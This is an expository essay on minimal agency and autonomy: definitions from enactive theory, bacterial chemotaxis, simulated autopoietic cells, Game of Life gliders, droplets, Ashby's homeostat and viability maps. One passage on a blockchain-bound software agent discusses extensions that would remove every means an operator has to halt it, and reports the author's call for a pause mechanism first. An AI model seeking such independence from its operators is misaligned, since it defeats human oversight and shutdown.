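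The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments on its surface. Rotation in one direction drives it forward in a roughly straight line, called a run. A brief rotation in the other direction makes it tumble, which leaves it facing a roughly random direction. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) explains how the bacterium climbs a gradient of an attractant with only these two movements. It compares the present concentration with the recent one, runs if the concentration is rising and tumbles if it isn't, so it spends more time running up the gradient than down it. It detects only the change in concentration as it swims, and has no map of the gradient.

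Under the definition, a system *S* is an agent *for a particular coupling C* with an environment *E*. The bacterium can be an agent in its swimming but not in the osmosis through its membrane. The table therefore lists interactions.

*S* must be an open autonomous system that is operationally closed, meaning its processes sustain one another, and precarious, meaning each process would run down without the others. The metabolic reactions and membrane upkeep of a bacterium in a drop of pond water form such a system. The diffusion of sugar through the water is not part of it, because the sugar would go on diffusing if the bacterium were gone. The system's individuality follows from this condition, because the dependencies between processes determine what is part of the system.

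The environment then consists of the outside processes that can affect *S* and that *S* affects in turn. The sugar near the bacterium is part of its environment because the bacterium consumes it. Taken literally, the clause excludes the sun from a plant's environment because plants do not affect the sun, but it can include the light that strikes the leaves.

*S* must also depend on conditions that *S* itself specifies and that the environment may or may not supply. The bacterium's metabolism determines how much sugar it needs, and the water may or may not contain that much. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions speed up so much that waste accumulates faster than it can leave. Nobody has to choose 57°C as the standard for this cell, because its own chemistry sets the limit, and a cell with different reactions would have a different one. This dependence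 is the source of normativity, since the different ways the network could stop maintaining itself give rise to different norms.

The rest of the definition requires the bacterium to modulate the coupling adaptively, which rules out a passive thing that lives or dies by luck. *Modulation* here means a change, dependent on *S*, in the constraints that determine how *S* and *E* interact. The bacterium makes such a change when it alters how often its flagella reverse, which affects how much sugar it will meet next. The change is *adaptive* if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*, and more sugar helps to keep the metabolism going. Asymmetry follows from these clauses. They also link back to individuality, because by swimming the bacterium helps to sustain the organisation that makes it an individual.

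A tornado does not meet the 2009 definition. It helps maintain its own pattern by dissipating energy, and it changes its surroundings. But Barandiaran points out that when the temperature or pressure shifts, the tornado disappears and can do nothing to survive.

The adaptive clause is weaker than it looks because it requires only a helpful effect. A tremor that happened to warm a freezing patient would seem to satisfy it, though tremors are the standard example of movement without a norm. Di Paolo's own earlier account of adaptivity is stricter. It requires the system to distinguish between tendencies towards the limit of its viability and tendencies away from it.

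### Sufficient for agency, but not necessary

A living thing meets every condition when its circumstances require it to regulate its interactions, so Barandiaran and colleagues call life sufficient for agency. The qualification about circumstances excludes interactions such as passive osmosis, in which a living cell is not an agent.

The three conditions do not mention life, as Tomczyk also notes, so an agent need not be alive. The processes that sustain one another need not be chemical either. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, and Christensen and Hooker, had tied autonomy to metabolism or biological organisation, but Barandiaran and colleagues, like Varela, do not. They expect living things to provide the clearest examples, while allowing that something that sustains itself in another way, perhaps a web of habits, could be an agent in its own right. An artificial system's lack of a metabolism therefore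 does not by itself rule out agency.

### No central controller with a fixed norm

In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues add a requirement that they regard as implicit in the definition and hard to state fully. The regulation must emerge from the system as a whole, not from a single part that regulates the rest.

If part of the system regulates by a fixed norm, it will keep enforcing that norm even when a change in the system's condition changes what the system needs. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that such a part acts on the system like an external constraint, even though it is inside the system. They suggest that, by logical necessity, only regulation that involves the whole system can be sensitive to norms that arise from the whole.

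Their best example, chemotaxis in *E. coli*, may not meet this requirement. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* is not attracted to some chemicals it metabolises extensively, and is attracted to some it cannot metabolise. Biologists concluded that the sensors and flagella work independently of metabolism in the short term. If so, *E. coli* will swim towards a useless chemical that excites the right sensors, however hungry it is. That is very close to a subsystem with a fixed norm, which is presumably why the table specifies chemotaxis that depends on metabolism.

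Egbert and colleagues collect evidence that chemotaxis can depend on metabolism in this way. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble an attractant but that it cannot metabolise. If experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the bacteria stop moving towards it but still move towards the others. *E. coli* shows signs of the same dependence. Adler had found that it was not attracted to glycerol, which it metabolises, but a later group saw it move towards glycerol at similar concentrations. Egbert and colleagues also simulated a bacterium with no sensors, in which a product of metabolism directly sets the probability of tumbling. It still reaches food, so a system can regulate its movement without a separate controller.

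The paradigm case therefore holds for *A. brasilense*, but for *E. coli* it depends on how much of the swimming responds to metabolism. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2013), Egbert cites evidence that *E. coli* has both kinds of mechanism. His simulations suggest why an organism would benefit from both, since a basic version of either one fails to prolong survival in some situations. A mechanism with fixed sensitivities can evidently be useful to the organism that contains it, so it is hard to accept that logic alone excludes it from the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues list reflexes as an open problem because a reflex works independently of the rest of the organism and yet serves it. The safer reading of the footnote is that an agent may contain such mechanisms, as long as its regulation does not consist entirely of them.

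### The weaknesses they admit

The most serious weakness concerns equation 3. It separates agent from environment only if *p* is a set of parameters, meaning conditions that stay fixed while the variables change, until the agent alters them. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as a parameter and what counts as a variable. For example, one modeller might treat the bacterium's rate of tumbling as a parameter that the bacterium adjusts from time to time, so equation 3 applies. Another might include the rate among the variables that make up *S*. Equation 3 then becomes part of equation 1, and the model describes two systems influencing each other with no asymmetry between them, even though the bacterium is the same.

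They reply, in part, that some constraints are non-holonomic, which means roughly that they cannot be written as an equation between the system's coordinates and so cannot be absorbed into the description in this way. Their example is the diver's relation to the cliff edge. The reply may work for cliffs, but it is not obvious that it works for tumbling rates, and Barandiaran and colleagues still ask for a principled way to account for the asymmetry. One idea is to compare the complexity of the mechanisms that generate behaviour with the complexity of the coupling, but they think progress is more likely to come from tying asymmetry to the regulation of norms. If they are right, we may not be able to test for asymmetry separately.

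The agent's boundary also raises difficulties. A spider's web helps to feed the spider and soon falls into disrepair without it. Under the wording of the autonomy clause, the upkeep of the web seems to belong to the spider as much as the upkeep of its legs does. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that regularly depend on the agent are part of it, and what status tools have. *Agency in the Age of AI* adds that people extend their thinking into their surroundings and spread agency across social networks, which can make it hard to separate agent from environment.

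They also leave open how a system can respond to its own norms. These norms arise from how all its processes depend on one another, so there is no single place where the system could access them.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that with a finished definition, we could take a set of equations with unlabelled variables and, almost automatically, identify the system and its environment, work out the norms, and decide whether the system is acting. The 2009 definition cannot yet do this because the asymmetry depends on how the modeller chose to write the equations, so that choice partly determines the result.

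### Three consequences for modelling

The definition affects how one would model an agent. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a loop of sensing and moving is too weak a condition for agency, so a simulated bacterium whose sensors drive its flagella must also be able to modulate that loop to qualify as an agent.

Scoring the simulated bacterium by how close it gets to the sugar and adjusting it to maximise the score does not help either, because the modeller chose the score. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which satisfies *only* norms imposed from outside, such as one that optimises an externally fixed function, should not be treated as a model of agency. Their wording allows for an optimised system that also has norms of its own, but good performance is not evidence that it has them.

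Finally, the bacterium's behaviour has to affect whether it survives. In many simulations, the creature swims just as well even if it never eats. Barandiaran and colleagues ask modellers to include some feedback from the agent's actions to the maintenance of its organisation, so that it benefits or suffers in ways that affect its continued activity. In 2009, most models covered only one side of this relationship. Some simulated the chemistry that builds an individual but not its behaviour, while others simulated behaviour but not what builds the individual. Both kinds can still be useful, since a model can explore one aspect of the definition without being an agent.

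## Individuality in simulated cells, droplets and software

Researchers have simulated self-made individuals since Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) published *Autopoiesis*, which included a computer model of something that makes its own parts and boundary. They wanted to show autopoiesis in a system simpler than any known cell. The model's rules are few enough to follow one at a time, and many later arguments about artificial individuals go back to them.

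### A cell on a grid

The model's world is a grid in which each square is empty or holds one particle. At the start, one or a few squares hold a catalyst and all the others hold substrate, the raw material. There are no links yet, the particles from which a membrane can form. Three reactions are possible:

```
production:  catalyst + 2 substrate  →  catalyst + link
bonding:     link + link + ...       →  chain
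decay:       link                    →  substrate
```

At each time step, the program first moves particles at random to neighbouring squares, with heavier particles pushing lighter ones aside. Catalysts are the heaviest and substrate the lightest. Substrate can pass through a single thickness of chain, but catalysts and free links cannot, and links in a chain stay where they are. Next, where two substrate particles lie beside a catalyst and each other, the program turns one into a link and deletes the other, leaving a hole that more substrate can drift into. A catalyst makes at most one link per step. The program then removes each link with a set probability. Each new or newly moved link bonds to suitable neighbours. It can have at most two bonds, at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so chains do not branch or fold back sharply.

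Sometimes a chain closes around a catalyst and forms a membrane. Substrate still gets in, but the catalyst and the links it makes can't get out. When a link in the membrane decays, a free link drifting inside may reach the gap and bond to the broken ends, so the membrane can outlast all its original links. If we stop the program while the membrane is closed, the particles stay in the same arrangement, but Varela, Maturana and Uribe say the result is a crystal and no longer an autopoietic unity.

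Repair is slow because a new link has to form and then drift to the right place. Varela, Maturana and Uribe found that no lasting cell appears unless the chance of decay is below about 0.01 per link per step. The smallest ring with any room inside needs about ten links. At a decay rate of 0.01, such a ring loses one link every ten steps on average, while a ring of forty loses one every two or three, so decay limits how large the cell can grow.

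The 1974 paper ends with a key of six questions for deciding whether something is autopoietic. The first three are whether it has a boundary, whether it has parts, and whether the properties of the parts determine how they interact. The fourth is whether the boundary holds together through interactions between its own parts, as bonded links do. The fifth is whether interactions within the unity produce the parts of the boundary, and the sixth is whether they also produce all the other parts. The sixth allows an exception for permanent parts that nothing in the unity produces, provided they are needed to produce something else. Without that exception the paper's model would fail the test, since no reaction in it makes a catalyst.

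The catalyst is a weakness in the model because it never decays and makes links just as well with no membrane around it. The membrane therefore depends on production, but production does not depend on the membrane, whereas in a living cell each depends on the other. Barry McMullin, in *Some Remarks on Autocatalysis and Autopoiesis*, later set a stricter requirement, that a boundary should be a product of the reaction network and should be able to keep two identically organised networks apart. He applied an informal test of this kind to several well-known simulations, including the 1974 model, and doubted that any of them qualified.

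### The rule that was missing

McMullin had tried to rebuild the model, and in 1997 reported "significant discrepancies" between its published rules and its published results. In the 1974 paper, the prose describes links as decaying back into substrate, but the corresponding step of the algorithm only removes the link. Since each link uses up two substrate particles, a program that followed this step exactly would slowly empty the grid.

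McMullin and Varela (1997), in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, found a worse problem when they ran a new version. Free links inside the membrane bonded with one another. The bonded links could not move, so they clogged the interior and were unavailable for repairs. The original program had avoided this with a rule that the 1974 paper never mentioned. Under this rule, which McMullin and Varela call chain-based bond inhibition, a free link next to an established chain cannot bond. They discovered the rule only by going through unpublished source code for an early version of the model. With the rule restored, cells formed spontaneously and persisted.

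The standard demonstration of autopoiesis therefore did not work as described for twenty-three years. The 1974 paper listed the properties its particles needed (specific reactions, ways of linking, mobility and decay) and called them all indispensable, but it left out another necessary property. In the repaired version, the individual still emerges from local interactions, since none of the rules refers to a cell or specifies that a membrane repairs itself. But it emerges only when somebody has chosen the interactions carefully, so the result is poor evidence that self-producing individuals arise easily.

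McMullin's review *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis* (2004) called the idea "very fruitful" and traced it back to John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata. Large problems remained open. No one had settled how models that follow each particle relate to coarser ones, or how either relates to chemistry in a test tube, and no one had shown substantial Darwinian evolution among lineages of simulated autopoietic individuals.

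### A glider in the Game of Life

Randall Beer, one of the engineers who defined "agent" in the 1990s, looked for an even simpler individual. Beer (2004), in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, chose the glider, a pattern in a grid world that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each square of the Game of Life is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live one survives only if it has two or three. All squares change at once. The glider consists of five live squares that pass through four configurations:

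```
. # .      # . #      . . #      # . .
. . #      . # #      # . #      . # #
# # #      . # .      . # #      # # .
```

After four steps the glider returns to its first configuration, one square further along the diagonal. At each step two of its five live squares die, two dead squares become live, and three stay live. Each of the original five squares dies at some point in the cycle, but the glider persists. A live square on its own would die at the next step, so each depends on the others. In this respect the glider is more precarious than the 1974 cell, whose catalyst persists without depending on anything else.

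In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer sorted everything that can happen to a glider into disturbances that destroy it and disturbances that don't. For example, a glider in the first configuration is destroyed if a single extra square comes alive two places to the left of its topmost square. The extra square touches none of the glider's live squares, but it gives a fourth live neighbour to a dead square that was about to come alive. Four is too many, so that square stays dead, and within three steps the glider has become a ring of six squares that never changes again. If the extra square is one place further left, it dies without affecting the glider, which moves on as usual.

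Beer then mapped how the glider responds to each disturbance it survives. He calls the result its cognitive domain, using "cognitive" in Maturana and Varela's very broad sense for the interactions a system can enter into without ceasing to be that system. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) extended the analysis to every life history a glider can have on sufficiently small grids, given how it and its surroundings constrain each other. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derived the limits of the glider's survival from its own closed network of processes, whereas most earlier work had set such limits from outside. Thomas Gaul remarks that researchers had mostly used such models as demonstrations and had seldom analysed them in depth.

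Beer's 2019 paper also shows how each life of a glider fits into the larger map of all the states the grid can pass through. We can predict every square without mentioning the glider, but that is not enough to make the glider dispensable. Someone who could follow every molecule in a drop of pond water would not need to mention the bacterium in it either, and few people would conclude that there is no bacterium. The glider shows that the dependencies among processes can pick out an individual down to the exact square. It is harder to say whether an individual of this kind exists anywhere but in a description.

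### Individuals or descriptions of individuals

Varela, Maturana and Uribe thought their simulated cell was autopoietic in the space where its particles exist. They expressly allowed "any space" in place of physical space, and held that a unity maintaining itself is the same phenomenon in each. This is consistent with Maturana and Varela's account of life, which tied life to autopoiesis in *physical* space, so a simulated cell could be an individual without being alive. Varela later described building artificial living things as one of the main purposes of artificial life, since building something can prove a claim about life much as a successful prediction proves a claim in physics.

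Several philosophers and computer scientists have resisted the further claim, known as strong artificial life, that simulated cells can be alive. *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities* (Dorin, 1996) tested programs against the requirement of chemical autopoiesis in physical space. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Margaret Boden, 1999) distinguished three senses of metabolism. In the first, metabolism is only dependence on energy, and a virtual creature qualifies because the computer uses power. The second requires an energy budget of one's own, which virtual creatures lack but some robots could have. In the third and strongest, an organism uses its energy budget to build and maintain its own body, which excludes both virtual creatures and robots that are not made of biochemicals. Boden held that autopoiesis, like her strongest sense, permits artificial life made from biochemicals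 and rules out life in software.

Thompson (1997) reached a similar conclusion from the genetic code. A DNA triplet specifies an amino acid because of how molecules physically interact in the cell, even though the relation looks purely formal, like something a program could copy. Thompson argued that form of this kind depends on what the material does, so life cannot exist in a purely computational medium. Bich and Arnellos set a slightly less strict requirement. They hold that autopoiesis needs a domain in which things transform and decay as molecules do, but they don't simply equate that domain with chemistry.

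Individuality is supposed to depend on organisation. A game of chess on a screen is a real game of chess, because a game consists of moves made by certain rules and the material of the pieces doesn't matter. If individuality is like chess in this respect, the simulated cell of 1974 is an individual. The familiar comparison with a simulated storm, which doesn't make the computer wet, is less apt because wetness depends on water.

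There are two reasons to doubt that it is. Decay in the model is a number the programmer sets. At zero, the membrane lasts forever without repair, and the supposed need for self-maintenance disappears. A defender can fairly reply that this change creates a different universe, and that we would be just as durable if someone rewrote the laws of chemistry. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, another of Beer's papers, does treat the rules of the Game of Life as a physics from which a kind of chemistry emerges.

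The other reason is harder to answer. Two squares that count as neighbours on the grid may be stored far apart in the computer's memory, and they are neighbours only because the program treats them so. The memory keeps its contents by the same electrical processes whether or not the contents describe a closed membrane. If the membrane breaks, the computer is no worse off. Nothing in the hardware therefore depends on the simulated cell in the way that the molecules of a bacterium depend on the bacterium. Once we accept the grid, the cell's boundary follows from the rules without any observer drawing it. But somebody had to decide that these memory states make up a grid. It seems right to call the simulated cell an individual relative to its rules, which falls short of what Barandiaran and colleagues ask of an agent. (Whether the computer running the program could be autonomous is a separate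 question.)

### Droplets and lipid cells

Real chemistry removes this difficulty, because a droplet is a droplet whether or not anyone interprets it as one. Varela, Maturana and Uribe suggested such a test in 1974. They described a liposome, a tiny bubble with a fatty membrane, whose contents would produce the membrane's molecules by reactions possible only at the concentrations inside. They thought chemists could already attempt it, and noted that nobody had.

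In *Fatty Acid Chemistry at the Oil–Water Interface* (2007), Martin Hanczyc and colleagues describe oil drops that swim. They loaded the drops with a chemical that reacts with water to form a fatty acid, and placed them in an alkaline solution. The fatty acid acts like soap and lowers the surface tension where it forms. The uneven tension sets up currents inside the drop, which carry more of the chemical to the surface, where it reacts and keeps the currents going. The drops swam for as long as this continued, and moved in a consistent direction when the solution contained a chemical gradient.

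The drop fails the individuality condition, even though it behaves more like an animal than the 1974 cell does. It may look like an individual because it has a circle of processes that would run down if any part stopped, but those processes sustain its movement, and the drop can exist without them. Oil and water separate by themselves, so a drop that has used up its fuel is still a drop. It also makes none of its own oil or fuel, which the experimenters supply. As the reaction went on, some drops turned into layered structures resembling vesicles, so the process produced something other than the swimming drop, which makes it allopoietic by Maturana and Varela's standard.

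In *On the Way towards 'Basic Autonomous Agents'* (2008), Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Fabio Mavelli simulated vesicles whose membranes contain both lipids and short peptides, and whose internal reactions supply membrane material. When reactions run inside a closed membrane, their products build up and draw in water by osmosis, and eventually the membrane may burst. Peptides inserted into the membrane could form channels that let substances through, giving the cell some control over its internal conditions. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli thought that minimal agents would appear once a cell could couple its reactions to transport across its membrane in this way. Their simulations showed that more work was needed first, because the inserted peptides also change how far the membrane can stretch and what it lets through.

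In the 1974 model, the programmer decides that substrate can pass through the membrane and links cannot. In the 2008 model, the membrane's permeability depends on what the cell has put into it, so the boundary and the reactions affect each other. The 1974 catalyst did not depend on the boundary in this way. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli also do not need to claim that their program is an individual. It describes a cell that chemists might make, and that cell, if it worked, would be the candidate for individuality. In a thesis on protocells, Shirt-Ediss argues that laboratory research on the origins of life has largely not been concerned with autonomy.

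### An agent bound to a key

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) asks whether a cryptographic key could make a software agent, which has no membrane, an individual. Suzuki builds an example on a test version of Solana, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can alter it.

The agent is a small neural network with 416 weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. A standard formula computes the weights from the agent's private key, a secret string of 32 bytes. At registration, the agent's operator places a fingerprint of the weights on the blockchain, with a proof that the weights and the agent's public key come from the same secret, which the proof doesn't reveal. At every later step, the operator's machine must prove that it ran the network with those weights, starting from the last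 recorded state, and must sign the result with the private key. If anyone substitutes other weights, the blockchain rejects the step. Suzuki ran the agent for 2.36 days, with two restarts and no rejected steps. Other agents on blockchains are usually identified by a document or token, which stays the same if someone swaps the program behind it.

A further version adds what Suzuki calls a metabolic cost. Each step takes 10,000 lamports, Solana's smallest unit of currency, from the agent's account, and the agent can't continue once the balance falls to 10 million. Over 168 steps the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million, which left enough for 32 more steps. The currency on the test network is free and has no monetary value.

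Suzuki adopts Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, which are individuality, asymmetry and normativity. He claims only individuality, in the limited sense that the agent is identifiable and persists under its key, and he says this is not autopoietic self-production. He presents the work on asymmetry and normativity as first steps, and grants that an imposed fee that halts the agent does not give it a norm of its own.

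Even the limited claim uses "individuality" in a different sense from Barandiaran and colleagues, who require the agent's activity to help produce whatever sets it apart. Here the key determines the weights, and the weights determine the behaviour, but nothing the agent does helps to produce or preserve the key. The formula is even designed so that nobody can work out the key from the weights. If the agent stops for a year, the key will still work, and the operator can quickly recompute the weights from it. The account does shrink with each step, but only the operator or another donor can refill it. By the 1974 test, the agent's own operation produces neither its boundary nor its parts.

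The key also does not identify a single running system, because anyone who copies it can act as the agent. The same key can register an agent under another program or on another blockchain, with a separate history. A key held in this way is more like a passport that is extremely hard to forge than a membrane.

In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas says that the identity people grant an artefact requires a continuous memory in those who grant it. A blockchain fits this account because it is a public memory, though here machines grant the identity according to fixed rules. Suzuki made those rules unusually hard to change, and in August 2026 gave up the power to do so. This protects the identity from arbitrary changes, but the agent still doesn't produce that identity itself.

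Suzuki's survey of related work includes a program that comes closer in one respect, because its output helps its lineage continue. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami built a contract on the Ethereum blockchain that sells digital artworks to pay for copies of itself. Varela, Maturana and Uribe would have called this reproduction, which they regarded as secondary because an individual has to exist before it can be copied.

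An agent would have a much better claim to maintain itself if it earned enough to pay for its own computing, kept its key where no operator could reach it, and stopped permanently when its money ran out. Suzuki considers most of these extensions and adds reproduction. He observes that together they would remove every means a single operator now has to halt the agent, and says that a way for others to vote to pause it should be in place first.

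## Norms, viability and adaptivity

The fee that can halt Suzuki's blockchain agent doesn't give the agent a norm of its own, because Suzuki imposed the fee. Nobody imposed a bacterium's need for sugar, but that alone can't make the need a norm. Nobody imposed a puddle's need for cool weather either, and drying up isn't bad for the puddle. Enactive writers therefore have to explain what makes some events good or bad *for* an organism, beyond the fact that it can cease to exist.

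### Self-production as a source of value

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) starts from a problem in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant thought that nobody could make sense of an organism without treating its parts as serving a purpose, and that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. He never settled whether organisms really have purposes or whether human minds can't help seeing them there. Weber and Varela think the theory of autopoiesis shows that the purposes are real.

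Weber and Varela (2002) argue that because an autopoietic system produces itself, it has a basic purpose of maintaining its own identity. A second purpose, sense-making, follows from the first because the system depends on its surroundings. Whatever preserves autopoiesis is good for the system and something to approach, and whatever threatens it is bad and something to avoid. This reversed the view Varela had shared with Maturana in 1972, that living things are purposeless.

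Weber and Varela also use an argument from Jonas, who held that "life can only be known by life". On his view, we know from our own experience what a purpose is because we want to go on living. When we see a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, we can recognise the same striving in it because we are organisms too. This argument has some force when applied to a dog, but applying it to a bacterium assumes the likeness that is in dispute, since the human wish to live belongs to a creature with a brain. The case for purpose in bacteria therefore has to rest mainly on the argument from self-production.

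### The all-or-nothing problem

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) shared the aim but found a gap in that argument. By Maturana and Varela's definition, a system either has an autopoietic organisation or lacks it. A bacterium with food for a day and one with food for a minute are equally autopoietic. If the only standard is whether autopoiesis continues, both meet it fully until they die, and then they no longer exist to be judged by it. Such a standard can't explain why hunger or damage makes a living thing worse off, or why an organism should act before it is too late.

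Merely withstanding trouble does not fill the gap. A cell with a thick wall may survive a hot afternoon without doing anything about the heat. Di Paolo calls this robustness and distinguishes it from adaptivity, which he defines by reference to the limit of viability, the edge of the range of states in which the system can go on existing as the system it is. His definition has three parts:

- In some circumstances, the system can regulate its own states and its relation to its environment.
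- When its state is close enough to the limit, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from tendencies that lead away, and acts on the difference.
- As a result, it turns tendencies of the first kind into tendencies of the second, or brings them closer to that, and so does not cross the limit.

As an invented example, suppose a system dies when its energy store is empty. The store holds 3 units and loses 1 unit a second.

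```
Seconds elapsed                          0   1   2   3   4
Energy if intake never changes           3   2   1   0   dead
Energy if intake rises after 2 seconds   3   2   1   2   3
```

Without a change, the store reaches zero in three seconds. The adaptive system raises its intake while 1 unit remains, turning a loss of 1 unit a second into a gain of 1. A system that could detect only whether it was still alive would get its first warning at zero, when it could no longer respond. If the store had started at 300 units, the system would have been robust, because it would have lasted five minutes without adapting.

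The second row also shows why the definition refers to tendencies. The store holds 2 units after one second, when it is falling, and again after three, when it is rising. A system that registered only the level would treat the two moments alike. Once the direction matters, one living system can be doing worse than another, and Di Paolo concludes that sense-making requires adaptivity as well as autopoiesis.

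Barrett examines this "normative turn" in enactive theory and thinks that adaptivity clarifies the link between making oneself and making sense of the world but leaves the nature of value ambiguous. He asks whether a purely proscriptive norm, one that only rules things out, can be enough. In the illustration, the limit rules out zero. A store that stays at 1 unit and one that stays at 3 both satisfy it, and because neither is falling, the definition gives no reason to prefer the second, even though most of what we call doing well involves more than avoiding a limit.

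### Ashby's homeostat

The idea of a living thing as a system that keeps itself within limits is older than enactivism. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early cyberneticist, set it out in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He called quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar *essential variables*, because an animal dies if they leave a certain range, and he counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them within that range. Bich and Arnellos discuss Froese and Stewart's proposal that Ashby is also a source of the enactive notion of autonomy.

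Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 to show how a system could return to within its limits without instructions for doing so. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the others, so a movement in one unit disturbed them all. These disturbances died away or grew depending on the units' settings. When a magnet swung too far, a switch replaced that unit's settings with another set, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. This repeated until the machine reached a combination that kept all four magnets near the centre. If an experimenter reversed one of the connections, the homeostat would change settings in the same way until it was stable again.

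The homeostat found its own settings, but Ashby chose the limits within which its magnets had to stay. Nothing in the machine depended on his choice. No part of it would decay if a magnet stayed beyond its limit for hours, and the machine would have worked just as well with a different limit. The limit of Barandiaran and Egbert's imaginary cell, by contrast, comes from the cell's own chemistry.

The homeostat also changed its settings only after a magnet had crossed the limit, which would be too late if crossing it were fatal. In a system with a lethal limit, an engineer can easily correct this by placing the trigger some way inside that limit. The homeostat has no lethal limit, and moving the trigger would not create one.

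### Bacteria that swim by their metabolism

A modeller who wants such a limit can make behaviour depend on processes that really would run down. In *Integrating behavior and autopoiesis*, Egbert and Di Paolo (2009) built a computational model to study how behaviour and autopoiesis might be connected, and drew three conclusions. First, mechanisms of behaviour can depend on mechanisms of self-production yet remain distinct from them. Second, an operationally closed network can change its organisation over time while remaining closed. Third, a system that adjusts its behaviour only by how well its self-production is going is limited in what it can achieve, and it can avoid those limits with a behavioural mechanism partly decoupled from self-production.

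The sensorless bacterium that Egbert and colleagues simulated in 2010 is an extreme case of behaviour that depends on self-production. They began by asking what a metabolism must have at the very least, and settled on a flow of matter, a flow of energy, and an organisation that ceases to exist if it goes without either for long enough. They reduced all this to one reaction, in which a catalyst helps to make more of itself:

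```
                        catalyst
material + energy source   →   more catalyst + waste
```

Each simulated bacterium lives in a square world, 200 units on a side, that contains gradients of the two resources. At every step the program calculates how much of each resource enters the bacterium from its immediate surroundings, how much catalyst the reaction makes and how much breaks down. Like *E. coli*, the bacterium either runs or tumbles. The only link between its chemistry and its movement is that its chance of tumbling is directly proportional to its concentration of catalyst.

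When the bacterium is starving, it has little catalyst, so it seldom tumbles and travels a long way. In a rich spot, its catalyst builds up, so it tumbles nearly all the time and stays roughly in place. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy selective stopping, and it is simpler than the gradient climbing of *E. coli*. When Goldstein and Soyer evolved signalling pathways for simulated bacteria, selective stopping appeared comparatively easily, but gradient climbing appeared only under special conditions. Goldstein and Soyer speculated that a by-product of metabolism might control tumbling directly, and Egbert and colleagues built their 2010 model to find out what that would achieve.

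The model reproduced some of the behaviour that biologists had observed in *Azospirillum brasilense*. This soil bacterium ignores chemicals it can't metabolise, and it stops pursuing any attractant while another usable food is present. The tumbling rule accounts for both patterns. A chemical that yields no catalyst can't alter the swimming, and a bacterium already making plenty of catalyst from one food will tumble on the spot whatever else is nearby. Under the mechanism most biologists describe for *E. coli*, each such adjustment would need a separate sensor or signal. Egbert and colleagues offered the model as a proof of concept and did not claim that any real bacterium uses exactly this mechanism.

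The program contains no instruction to seek food, and the reaction determines what counts as food. If the bacterium acquired a new reaction that used a different chemical, it would begin to linger near that chemical without any change to the rule for tumbling. In this respect the model improves on the homeostat. But the modellers chose the rule. If they had reversed it, so that more catalyst meant less tumbling, the bacterium would tend to linger where it starved and leave the places that fed it. It would still need the same resources to persist. So the chemistry determines what the bacterium needs, but doesn't by itself guarantee that it will act accordingly. In nature, evolution presumably accounts for the match between needs and behaviour.

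The tumbling rule also responds to the level of catalyst, not to whether that level is rising or falling. A starving bacterium that has just entered a rich patch still has very little catalyst, and may run straight out of the other side. By the strict wording of Di Paolo's definition, the bacterium does not distinguish a tendency towards death from a tendency away from it. Such problems are a reason to add a mechanism that responds directly to the surroundings. Egbert showed in his 2013 simulations that a simple switch can be enough to combine the two kinds of behaviour, though he had to build in the switch as well.

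### Computing the viable region

In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert separated the processes that establish a norm from the behaviour that follows it. They coupled a minimal simulated metabolism to a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients, and derived the norm from the metabolism alone. They held the supply of resources constant and worked out whether the metabolism would settle at a level where it could continue or dwindle to nothing. Repeating this for each supply level and each state of the metabolism produced a map. It includes a *viable region*, where the system survives if conditions stay as they are, and a *precarious region*, where the system is still alive but tends to die unless conditions change.

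A simpler equation than theirs shows how such a map comes about. Let *c* be the amount of catalyst in a cell and *R* the supply of resources outside it, in arbitrary units:

```
dc/dt = R·c²/(1 + c²) − c
```

The first term is production and the second is decay. Production depends on *c*², so a cell with very little catalyst makes hardly any more. The catalyst level is steady when production equals decay, which happens at *c* = 0 and wherever *R* = (1 + *c*²)/*c*. With a supply of 2.5, the steady levels are 0, 0.5 and 2. A cell that starts above 0.5 settles at 2, while one that starts below 0.5 loses all its catalyst. If the supply is below 2, decay exceeds production at every level above zero, and the cell dies whatever its starting level.

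| Catalyst, *c* | Supply, *R* | Outcome if the supply stays the same | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | Catalyst rises to 2 | Viable |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | Catalyst dwindles to 0 | Precarious |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | Catalyst rises to about 2.6 | Viable |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | Catalyst dwindles to 0 | Precarious |

The cell in the second row will die where it is, but it would recover if the supply rose above 2.9. Barandiaran and Egbert call the change in conditions that would return a system to its viable region the *normative field*. On their definition, behaviour follows the norm if its effect correlates positively with this field. This cell therefore follows the norm if it swims to a place with a supply of 3 and violates it if it swims to one with a supply of 2. The figure of 2.9 follows from the rates of production and decay, so nobody had to choose it.

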